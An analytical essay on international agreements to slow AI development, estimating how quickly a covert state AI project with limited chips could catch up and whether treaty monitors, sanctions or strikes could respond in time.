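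A covert AI project might succeed without outsiders noticing, because its organisers could keep using the model in secret, at least for a while. A nuclear test, by contrast, shakes the ground, and seismologists in other countries can often detect it. The forecast after five years in which monitors found nothing assumed that everyone would know if a project had already succeeded. If success could stay hidden, the same inputs would give a 3% chance that a three-year project had already reached its goal.

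## How fast a hidden project would progress

The times that covert projects needed in the examples so far (three, six or ten years) were assumptions. Estimating the time has to start from the project's chips and how quickly its methods improve.

### Chips, research and AI assistance

Developers can build a more capable AI by training it with more computing power or by using that power more efficiently. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a framework that multiplies the two:

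effective compute = software × physical compute

In the framework's example, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. "Software" here means anything that reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability, including better training data and algorithms. A project with 1/200 of the usual number of chips could therefore build the same model if its software were 200 times as efficient.

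Improving AI software requires experiments, which run on the same chips as training. A project short of compute therefore has smaller training runs and fewer chances to find the improvements that would make up for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing an idea properly takes 1,000 H100e running for a month, that one idea in 500 is valuable, and that half of all research chips run such tests. A field with 100 million H100e for research would then find 100 valuable ideas a month, while a project with 500,000 would find one every two months.

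That probably exaggerates the difference, because competing companies test many of the same ideas and a small project can start with the most promising ones. A simple formula that allows for this is

research speed = (experiment compute)^a × (research labour)^(1 − a),

where a is between 0 and 1. Gan's baseline, in which four times the compute doubles the speed of research, corresponds to a = 0.5. A project with a two-hundredth of the field's compute and just as much labour would then do research at a fourteenth of the field's speed. If it also had only a hundredth of the researchers, it would work at 1/141 of that speed.

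AI systems that do research could replace the missing people, but they need chips too. If the project gave them half its chips, having fewer chips for experiments would slow research by 29%, and the AI systems would have to double the project's labour to make up for it. If they multiplied labour by 100, research would go seven times as fast as before, or about a twentieth as fast as the field. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast combined compute with algorithmic progress, and later forecasting models added the speed-up from AI that automates research.

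### The gap in computing power

Plan A's covert project has about 500,000 H100e. Roughly half of the world's 200 million at the start of 2029 are used for declared AI research and development, so the hidden project is short by a factor of 200. If it gets no more chips, better software has to close the whole gap. With software that becomes g times as efficient every year, the project matches the frontier of the agreement's first day after

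ln(200) / ln(g) years.

A member of the Plan A team used a different comparison in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, where the covert project has about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. The choice makes a large difference:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Years to close a 200-fold gap | Years to close a 30-fold gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
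| 1.5× | 13 | 8.4 |
| 3× | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 6× | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 16× | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The 30-fold and 200-fold gaps are compatible if the 30-fold gap compares the hidden project with a single lab. A lab with 30 times the project's 500,000 H100e would have 15 million, or 15% of the compute used for declared research. Since a lab trains its best model on its own chips, a project trying only to match that model faces a gap closer to 30-fold. The 200-fold gap is a better measure of how many more experiments the rest of the world can run in the meantime.

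A hidden project can reduce either gap by training for longer. If the frontier model took three months to train and the hidden project trains for a year, it gets four times as much computation from each chip. With a 200-fold gap, the hidden project then finishes its model half a year sooner at 3× and 2.7 years sooner at 1.5×. Chip failures lengthen the delay. If 10% of the hidden chips fail every year, it grows from 13 years to nearly 18 at 1.5×, but only from 4.8 years to 5.3 at 3×.

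The project might also start with the frontier model, because its own country's companies built it or because someone stole the weights. It would then have a capable research assistant from the start and would not need to train a model to reach the existing frontier. To train a better model, it would still need more effective compute than the original developers used, so the gap in chips would still matter.

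### How fast software has improved

Many published estimates of algorithmic progress are around 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. One of these comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used the prices companies charge to run their models. The price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After limiting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, the paper attributed about 3× a year to algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2–6× from a 2024 study of training.

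Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, so that even models never tested on the same benchmark can be compared. It estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50.

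MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level with less compute than any model before them, and fits a trend line for each level. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year, while an average weighted by the author's judgement gave about 60. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

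A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. The commenter agreed that the 3× figure from older studies was too low. That figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and leaves out the later training that has recently produced many of the gains.

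Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of this research, collected estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year. It gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. It also reports an argument by Parker Whitfill of MIT about a previous paper by the same author. That paper assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time, which Whitfill argued could have made its estimated rate up to nine times too fast.

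At 10× a year, a hidden project would close a 200-fold gap in 2.3 years. Across the review's interval for that rate, it would take between 1.4 and 7.6 years.

These estimates mostly measure catch-up progress, meaning how fast the resources needed to reproduce an existing capability decline. That is the right measure for a project trying to match the frontier as it stood on the agreement's first day. Once the project has caught up, it has to produce capabilities that no one has published a method for, and the catch-up rate may be a poor guide to how long that takes.

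### Why a hidden project might be slower

The measured rates of progress come from a field with many competing companies, fast-growing compute and ample funding. Epoch AI argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A government could afford that, but more people would learn about the project if it bought from the usual suppliers.

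Some of the progress also comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the computation used to train that model. Distillation can help a covert project that has access to a stronger model. It is most useful for catching up, because a project at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

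The size of the gains can also depend on the size of the training run. An influential estimate put the total efficiency gain over ten years at 22,000×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later compared modern methods with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. It suggests that the gain could be only about 20×, or 1.35× a year, at the small scale of 10^16 FLOP. At the scale of leading models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

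This suggests that a few old inventions kept yielding larger gains as the field's training runs grew. The compute used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A hidden project with a fixed stock of chips would get the gains those inventions yield at its scale, and would then need new inventions to improve further.

The rate of 1.35× a year shouldn't be applied to Plan A's covert project, because that project would have far more compute than the study considered. Running at 40% of full speed, 500,000 H100e perform 10^23 FLOP in about eight minutes. The study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the study's conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested whether gains still depend on scale in the same way at the sizes a state project could reach.

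### Plan A's estimate

The AI Futures Project's conclusion that a covert project would need more than a decade depends on the covert project improving its software much more slowly than the field has in the past. One reader took the branch on the Chinese project to mean that it would reach "TED-AI" (the AI Futures Project's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all intellectual work) in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. In the alternative scenario without a deal, developers race to superintelligence by 2031, so the reader asked why a hidden project would take over ten years to do about one year of work.

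A co-author answered that compute drives most of the progress and the covert project has very little of it. The formula for research speed shows how a shortage of compute alone could slow the project. With a = 0.5 and a 200-fold shortage, work that takes the field a year takes the hidden project 14 years, even if it has just as much labour. But the result is very sensitive to a, and the same work takes 5 years if a is 0.3 and 41 years if a is 0.7. With a 30-fold shortage and a = 0.5, it takes 5.5 years.

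Plan A also limits the progress that a hidden project could copy. The participating governments agree to get most of their improvement from larger training runs and can ban lines of research they consider dangerous. Another Plan A author, imagining a longer shutdown of AI development, described a covert project that improved its algorithms by "an OOM or two" (a factor of 10 to 100) between 2030 and 2040, or 1.3× to 1.6× a year. This was only an illustration, but it suggests that Plan A's authors expect a rate near the top row of the table when the field is no longer advancing quickly.

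The estimate also assumes that a covert project gets little help from declared AI systems. In Plan A, companies sell access to AI at the level of top human experts, which would greatly help a project short of researchers. The plan relies on monitoring how people use those systems. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team member argued that it would be very hard for a covert project to use them for AI research without anyone noticing. If that monitoring failed, the project could get research labour without using its own chips.

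The same comment puts the chance that such a project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%. This figure already accounts for the chance that monitors find the project, so a forecaster shouldn't use it as f(s) in the two-clock model and then multiply it by the chance of escaping detection. The authors say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain about this part of the plan.

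### The effect of starting later

In the scenario, the deal begins about one year before the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI that can take over the programming work of AI research. The co-author who found covert projects much more worrying from that point on thinks the outlook is very good with this start date and would be even better with an earlier one.

The growth of effective compute before a deal shows how much a year can matter. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves 3×, effective compute grows 15-fold. Suppose a covert project becomes dangerous once it can build an automated coder. For every year before that point that governments halt the frontier, the project has to make up another factor of 15 on its own:

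| When the frontier stops | Total gap | Years at 1.5× | Years at 3× | Years at 6× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the automated coder | 200 | 13 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| One year before | 3,000 | 20 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Two years before | 45,000 | 26 | 9.8 | 6.0 |

Stopping a year earlier delays the covert project by nearly seven years if its software improves 1.5× a year, but by only a year and a half at 6×. The middle row is also a rough check on Plan A. From that start, the project would need more than ten years only if its software improved by less than about 2.2× a year. That is just inside the range Epoch AI considers plausible for past rates, and restraints on research could lower the project's rate.

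The table leaves out AI assistance, which makes a delay in signing the deal even worse. A project that begins with an automated coder can replace much of its missing staff immediately, so its software may need less improvement and may also improve faster. If a one-year delay moved a project from the middle row at 1.5× to the top row at 3×, the time it needed would fall from 20 years to about 5.

As Plan A's ceiling on capability rises, the hidden project falls further behind the declared ones unless it can use what they learn. But the capability level at which it becomes dangerous stays the same, so a project ten years behind the declared labs can still start an intelligence explosion that they have agreed not to start.

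### Open research and leakage

A hidden project's own research may be very slow, so most of its progress would probably come from methods that others discover. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Plan A's transparency rule covers model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. According to the plan, algorithms are hard to keep from spreading, and with total transparency "we aren't even trying" to stop them.

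The paper argues that this drawback is acceptable partly because much of the progress won't transfer. A new architecture or a better training algorithm is easy to copy. Large collections of training tasks, software designed around particular hardware, and methods that only work with a lot of compute are much harder to use elsewhere. Governments would steer companies towards these less transferable improvements where they could. The reader who estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale would presumably expect this to work well.

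Transparency might also slow research down. A company that has to share its discoveries with competitors gains less from making them, so it would have less reason to invest in finding new algorithms. A co-author called this weaker incentive "a feature, not a bug". One commenter worried that companies would turn to research that pays off only with their own data or hardware. That would distort the field, but it would also hurt covert projects, because such research is the least useful to copy.

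Critics doubt that the incentive matters so much. One pointed out that Google published the transformer freely and that the companies now leading the field built on it. Researchers also publish for prestige or idealism, and a company can profit from being first even if others soon catch up. Another commenter expected regulators to be too slow and distracted to keep algorithmic progress below half its normal speed.

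The two effects of transparency can be compared in a simple example. Suppose open research improves software 3× a year when companies keep secrets, and a hidden project can use half of that progress (measured on a logarithmic scale). Transparency lets the project use 90% of it but may slow open research. The project's own work adds 1.08× a year, which is what a fourteenth of the field's speed amounts to. Closing a 200-fold gap then takes:

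| Share of open progress the project can use | Open research at full speed | Open research at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 8.5 years | 15 years |
| 90% | 5.0 years | 9.3 years |

If transparency halves the speed of open research, the hidden project needs 9.3 years instead of 8.5 under secrecy, so publishing everything is slightly safer. If transparency doesn't slow research at, all the time falls to 5 years. Publishing everything is safer only if transparency cuts the speed of open research to below 56% of what it would otherwise be, which is the ratio of the two shares (50/90). The sceptical commenter's limit of half speed would just meet this condition, but the shares are invented and small changes in them would reverse the result.

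How much open progress a hidden project can use matters more than the choice between secrecy and openness. If it can use only a tenth, it needs decades either way. Whether the usable share is closer to 10% or 90% is probably the most important unknown about leakage, and no good measurement of it exists.

The two governments could instead share research only with each other. One critic of Plan A proposed security clearances for researchers, penalties for spreading advanced methods, and Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's labs. This would keep new algorithms away from small groups around the world. It would do less to hinder the two governments, which are the most capable potential cheats, because both would learn of any breakthrough and either could use it in secret, as another commenter objected. The secrecy might barely slow a covert project run by one of them.

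Some readers would rather limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve at whatever pace that allows. One reader thought this could add 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A does nearly the opposite, expanding declared compute while restraining algorithms, because a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips. This approach protects better against cheating as long as governments can slow algorithmic research, which critics find the least believable part of the plan.

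### Whether more AI researchers can replace chips

A hidden project with a fixed stock of chips is close to a scenario that AI forecasters have debated for years, the "software intelligence explosion". In that scenario, AI can do AI research by itself, and better software lets the same chips run more and better automated researchers, who then improve the software again.

Forecasters summarise the argument in a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer. Suppose a covert project has fully automated its research and its first doubling takes a year. A 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings, which would take:

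- 3.2 years if r is 2
- 7.6 years if r is 1
- 25 years if r is 0.7

Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Some are based on software improving only 3× a year, and correcting that underestimate would raise them. But nearly all leave out the possibility that software gains depend on scaling up training runs, which would make an explosion on fixed hardware less likely. Epoch AI concludes that the net effect is unclear.

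Some historical evidence suggests that large advances need large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a member of a University of Chicago team, describes the team's literature review and small tests. They found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods in two leading models had needed less than 8 H100e. The two findings are compatible because a method can take little compute to discover and also contribute little.

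How much limited compute would slow a hidden state project depends on how much compute its experiments need. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, the project could repeat most of the experiments behind past advances very quickly. Compute would hold it back only if new advances had to be tested on models nearly as large as the ones that will use them, and if those models needed far more compute than the project has.

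Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a stronger conclusion from a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. They derive that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete must be proportional to growth in compute. Taken literally, this means a project whose compute never grew would make no progress except by copying. However, their model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. Its data also cover only 2019 to 2025, when compute and capabilities both grew at constant rates, so the data alone can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with a strict compute limit. Better data seems the more likely explanation for that improvement.

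A breakthrough that greatly reduced the compute needed for advanced AI would make most of these calculations irrelevant. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that human-level AI will come from researchers working with small models, and that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once someone publishes the right approach. The Plan A team replied, in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. People have long tried to build more brain-like AI without success, and the plan gives them no obvious new advantage. That is a reason to think such a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year, but the probability adds up over a long agreement. If it were 1% a year, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of a breakthrough within 15 years would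 be 14%.

There is also a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI automates R&D. A hidden project would face these limits too, since it would have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next. But they would hold back the declared field more, because 200 times as many chips wouldn't make it 200 times as fast if some research has to happen in sequence. The hidden project would then be less far behind than its share of the chips suggests.

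## Whether a response would come in time

Discovering a covert project doesn't change the timeline unless the government that finds it acts. Plan A puts the chance of a covert project winning below 10%, because the project would have to both stay undetected and progress fast enough, according to a passage that a reader quoted under a post by the AI Futures Project. This reasoning assumes that detection ends the project, but whether it does depends on how long the other side takes to respond and what the response does.

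### Catch-up time

In Gan's model of an agreed pause, if the follower secretly resumes its work, the leader stays paused until it has detected the cheating and completed its response, or until the agreed pause ends, whichever comes sooner. It restarts still ahead only if

min(D + ℓ, R) < catch-up time,

where D is the time until detection, ℓ is the response lag, and R is what remains of the pause.

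In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind, but it needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If its own research runs at a constant speed, then

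catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is progress from copying divided by progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that gets four fifths of its progress from copying has a u of about 4, which makes the catch-up time twice the lead.

Gan derived the four-fifths figure from two judgements, not from measurements. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan took a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, and solved for the speeds of research and copying that would produce both. At those speeds, copying supplies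 81% of the follower's initial progress. In the simpler constant-speed formula, the share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. If that is right, the leader has half as long to respond, even on the first day.

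### Why the leader has less time later in a pause

During an honest pause, both countries stop improving their AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes they keep adding chips and their computing power doubles every six months. Since quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research in the model, the follower could do its own research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Copying doesn't speed up in the same way, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls more slowly than its research speeds up.

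Suppose the leader needs ten months in total, from the day the cheating starts to the day its response is complete:

| Honest pause before the cheating starts | Catch-up time | Result of a ten-month response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 months | 2 months to spare |
| 6 months | 10.25 months | About a week to spare |
| 12 months | 8.61 months | 1.4 months too late |
| 18 months | 7.10 months | 2.9 months too late |
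| 24 months | 5.74 months | 4.3 months too late |

A monitoring system that was good enough when the agreement began would fail from about the seventh month on, even though the system had not got worse and the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

A leader that is slow to respond to cheating can still keep its lead if the pause ends soon enough. If the follower starts cheating a year into an eighteen-month pause, the leader restarts six months later, before the follower catches up, even if it has detected nothing. In a two-year pause, a follower that waits until about month 17 to start cheating won't catch up before the leader restarts.

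### Gan's remedies

The most direct remedy is to shorten the deadline for a response as the pause goes on, from nearly twelve months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Ending the pause sooner also works, but it gives up much of the agreement's benefit. In Gan's example, the leader could pause alone for twelve months, without an agreement or monitoring, and still be level with the follower at the end.

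Governments could also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader would lengthen it from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. These gains are useful, but two years of growing compute shorten the catch-up time by more than six months.

Gan then estimates how long both countries would find the agreement worth keeping. As catch-up time falls, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. With Gan's assumed payoffs, this happens at month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Each month the leader needs to restart after detection brings this point forward by about four months, to month 14.8 for a one-month lag and month 10.9 for a two-month lag. Halving the cost of monitoring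 delays it to month 31.8. Verifying that the follower does as much safety research as the leader delays it to month 25.5, because cooperation is then less risky and worth more to both countries.

Gan says that the values placed on survival and strategic control aren't based on evidence, so month 18.9 shouldn't be read as a forecast. The fall in catch-up time doesn't depend on those values.

### How far to trust the clock

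The model assumes the leader loses as soon as the follower draws level, which may be too strict. In the same example, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI, but the leader still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The twelve-month deadline therefore matters if a temporary lead is itself dangerous, for example because the follower could use it to attack. If only finishing first matters, the leader has much longer.

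The timeline also depends on the follower's compute growing. A project restricted to hidden chips can't double its stock every six months, and some of its chips will fail. If its stock were fixed, it would take the same time to catch up however long the honest developers had paused.

Fixed compute also explains how a twelve-month catch-up time can be consistent with Plan A's estimate that a covert project needs more than a decade. The twelve months are for reaching AI that already exists elsewhere, while the decade or more is for going well beyond it. Gan's follower does as much research of its own as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. By Gan's equations, a project with that research capacity would take about four years to get from the automated coder to TED-AI without copying if its compute doubled every six months, and about twenty years if its compute never grew. A response that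 comes too late to preserve the leader's advantage could therefore still come many years before it would be too late to prevent superintelligence.

Other assumptions overstate how long a cheater would take to catch up. A rival six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and 2.4 months a year later, so the ten-month response would always come too late. Gan also assumes that a follower keeping the agreement learns nothing from the leader during the pause. Under Plan A's open research, it could study the leader's methods during that time and start cheating with much of the copying already done.

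The length of the takeoff, meaning the time from the automated coder to TED-AI at full speed, matters much less. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months raises the catch-up time after two years only from 5.74 to 5.80 months.

### From first suspicion to action

Gan represents the response lag as a single number. A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. For a covert AI project, the lag begins with a first suspicion. Analysts then have to confirm the suspicion, leaders have to decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision.

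A first alarm is often wrong, so it needs to be confirmed, which takes time. In the earlier example with false alarms, one alarm raised the probability of a covert project from 20% to 43%. A second independent check of the same quality would raise it to 69% if it was also positive, and a third positive check would raise it to 87%. If each extra check took two months, reaching 87% would take four months. That is a third of a twelve-month catch-up time, but 70% of the 5.74 months available after two years. A government late in a pause would therefore have to act on weaker evidence or accept that its response might come too late.

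MIRI's proposed agreement would speed up confirmation by allowing challenge inspections on 24-hour timelines, if governments were willing to use them. Governments have been reluctant to use the equivalent power in the chemical weapons treaty and have never done so. The two sides may also disagree about what an inspection proved. Friedman points out that under Plan A they would still have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes.

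Deciding how to respond to a violation may take longer than confirming it. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it describes in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's compute, but contains no decision procedures. If an agreement did not define a serious violation in advance, officials would have to work out the definition after finding a possible one, which would delay the response.

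Governments have responded to secret nuclear sites at very different speeds. Israel bombed Syria's al-Kibar reactor within about six months of obtaining photographs that showed what the building was for. The United States bombed Iran's Fordow plant in 2025, about sixteen years after Western leaders announced its existence, with sanctions and a nuclear deal in between. Confirming the site's purpose was the hard part in Syria, whereas governments agreed early on what Fordow was and spent much longer on what to do about it.

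Preparation can shorten every stage. Take two invented governments:

| Stage | Unprepared | Prepared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirming the suspicion | 3 months | 1 month |
| Deciding on a response | 3 months | 1 month |
| Carrying it out | 2 months | 1 month |
| Response lag | 8 months | 3 months |

Both have the same monitors, who detect an undiscovered project at a rate of 0.1 per month. With Gan's catch-up times, the chance of responding before the follower draws level is:

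| When the cheating starts | Unprepared | Prepared | No response lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First day of the pause | 33% | 59% | 70% |
| After 1 year | 6% | 43% | 58% |
| After 2 years | 0% | 24% | 44% |

At the start, the unprepared government could match the prepared one by detecting projects 2.25 times as fast. After a year, it would have to detect them about nine times as fast. After two years, its response alone would take longer than the follower needs, so better detection, such as from more satellites, would not help unless the government also responded faster.

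Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, expects the United States and China to make a deal after a deadly AI accident. He told AI risk podcast host Shapira that the technology to verify Chinese compliance with confidence does not exist today. He and his brother Edouard want the United States to have enforcement tools ready beforehand. This seems right if the deal is made in a hurry, because governments would have little time to develop the tools between signing it and needing them.

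### What each response would do

The possible responses differ in how fast they take effect and in what they do to the covert project. Only the inspection deadline in this comparison comes from a published proposal, and the other speeds are rough judgements:

| Response | Speed once leaders decide | Effect on the covert project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resuming one's own AI work | Days or weeks | None |
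| Demanded inspection | 24 hours in MIRI's proposal, if the host allows it | None directly, though it may embarrass the host into closing the site |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Slows it, mostly by cutting off parts and new chips |
| Cyber sabotage | Days if agents already have access, otherwise months | Delays it until staff repair the damage |
| Seizing or destroying the site | Days to months, once someone has located it | Ends work there, but not at other sites |

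In Gan's model, the leader responds to a covert project by resuming work. A government can do this quickly and alone, without knowing where the covert project is. But resuming protects the leader's position, not the slowdown. The leader also restarts with all the compute it added during the pause. By Gan's figures, a full-speed takeoff that would have taken 18 months before the pause takes 11.2 months after a one-year pause and 3.6 months after a three-year pause. If the leader resumes after one year, it reaches TED-AI in about month 23. If both countries had kept to the full three years, the leader would have reached it in about month 40.

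In this example, the response brings TED-AI forward by more than 16 months, even if the covert project had fixed compute and was decades from building TED-AI by itself. A false alarm would bring it forward by just as much. A forecaster would therefore count a discovery followed by a race as an early arrival of transformative AI, although Gan's leader would count it as a success.

The leader may also find resuming too dangerous. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would do better to stay paused and let the follower advance. Resuming becomes worthwhile only after 6.1 months of safety research.

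The AI Futures Project worries that compute left idle under an agreement would cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement broke down. Plan A would make the build-up reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could destroy the chips the other had added since the deal, either with kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries so that they could be attacked. Destroying the chips would slow the race that follows a discovery, and it could be done quickly because both sides would have prepared for it. But kill switches can't reach undeclared chips. If both countries lost their new chips, the hidden project would keep all of its own and have a larger share of those remaining. *additional research for plan a* mentions a version of the plan that limits compute from the start, which would also stop Gan's clock.

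Sanctions act on the covert project more directly, but slowly. MIRI's proposal would start with them, then move to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can treat a violator, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. A covert AI project that already has its chips may need less from abroad than a weapons programme, at least until the chips start to fail.

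Attacks are the only responses in the table that can end the work against the host's will, and they carry the greatest risk of war. Monitors who learn from a defector that a project exists, but not where it is, can immediately impose sanctions or restart their own work, but they cannot attack the project until they locate it.

A fast, partial response can delay a project long enough for a slower, complete one to succeed. As an invented example, suppose monitors find a project a year before it would succeed, and confirming the site and preparing to seize it takes 18 months. The seizure would come six months too late. If sabotage three months after detection set the project back by a year, the project would need 24 months from detection, and the seizure would come in time. However, sabotage also warns the organisers, who may move the chips before the seizure.

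MIRI acknowledges in its post that countries with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they weren't sure that others could stop a violator.

### When the models already exist

Stopping a project becomes much harder once it has trained the AI it wanted. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive, so the project can still have a copy after losing its data centre and chips.

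Suppose the organisers have made ten copies, and that investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all ten is 60%. They also could not be sure that there were ten.

The same problem starts before training is complete, because developers regularly save the partly trained model in case of a fault. If a strike destroys the site a month before training would end, staff with a saved copy and a second site of the same size need only another month of training, so the strike delays the project by the time it takes to move. Without a second site, the strike may stop them for years. A forecaster should therefore treat an attack on one site as certain to end the project only if the project has no other chips to continue on.

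After training the model, the organisers would still need chips to run it. A few hundred chips could run a small number of copies, while hundreds of thousands could run a large automated workforce, including some copies doing AI research for the next model. Seizing most of the chips would greatly reduce what the organisers could do, even if they kept the weights.

Some time may also pass between the hidden model's creation and any transformation of the world. To turn the model into economic or military power, a state would probably have to build factories, robots and more data centres, and other countries would notice. The delay could be short if the model can quickly improve itself on the state's existing chips, or if it can hack well enough to do serious damage without any factories.

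Late discovery also changes which response makes sense. If a covert project is still years from success, a rival country that resumes its own AI work ends the slowdown for little benefit. Once the project has produced a dangerous model that nobody can reliably delete, building a comparable one may be the only way left to offset it, and doing so would end the slowdown regardless of which country had cheated.

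## Whether monitoring deters cheating or provokes a race

The earlier examples mostly assumed a fixed 20% chance that a government starts a covert project, but that chance should depend on how likely the government thinks it is to be caught. Better monitoring usually makes an attempt less likely, but monitors can also raise alarms that end an agreement nobody has broken.

### The break-even chance of being caught

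Let G be what a government gains if its covert project succeeds, and P what it loses if monitors catch the project in time to stop it. Both are measured against keeping the agreement. If q is the chance of being caught, cheating pays when

(1 − q) × G > q × P, or equivalently q < G / (G + P).

If G is four times P, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught exceeds 80%. If G and P are equal, the threshold is 50%.

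Here q is the probability that the project is detected at some point in its life, early enough to leave time for the response lag. In the two-clock model it equals 1 − exp(−h(T − L)), so the hazard needed for deterrence is ln(1 + G/P) / (T − L). If G is four times P and the lag is one year, that is 0.18 per year for a ten-year project and 0.80 for a three-year project. A hazard of 0.3 per year would deter the slow project but not the fast one, so fast projects are more likely to be attempted as well as more likely to succeed.

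The 32% chance of detection in Gan's main example is a threshold of this kind, and it is low because a cheat has more to lose than to gain. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Keeping the agreement is then worth 2.5, cheating successfully 3.2, and racing after being caught 1.0. The gain from cheating (G) is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught (P) is 1.5, which puts the threshold at 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The threshold depends on these illustrative values. If the follower expected only 40% of the control, whether both paused or both raced, it would have more to gain from cheating and less to lose from being caught, and its threshold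 would rise to 43%.

A government deciding whether to cheat acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Monitors can use a secret detection method to catch a project but not to deter one. Publicising the method might deter some governments but help others evade it.

Governments can also change G and P directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of defection to compare agreements. An agreement is more stable if being the first to break it adds little to a country's chance of winning the race, which keeps G small. It is also more stable if it greatly reduces catastrophic risk, because a defector brings that risk back by restarting the race.

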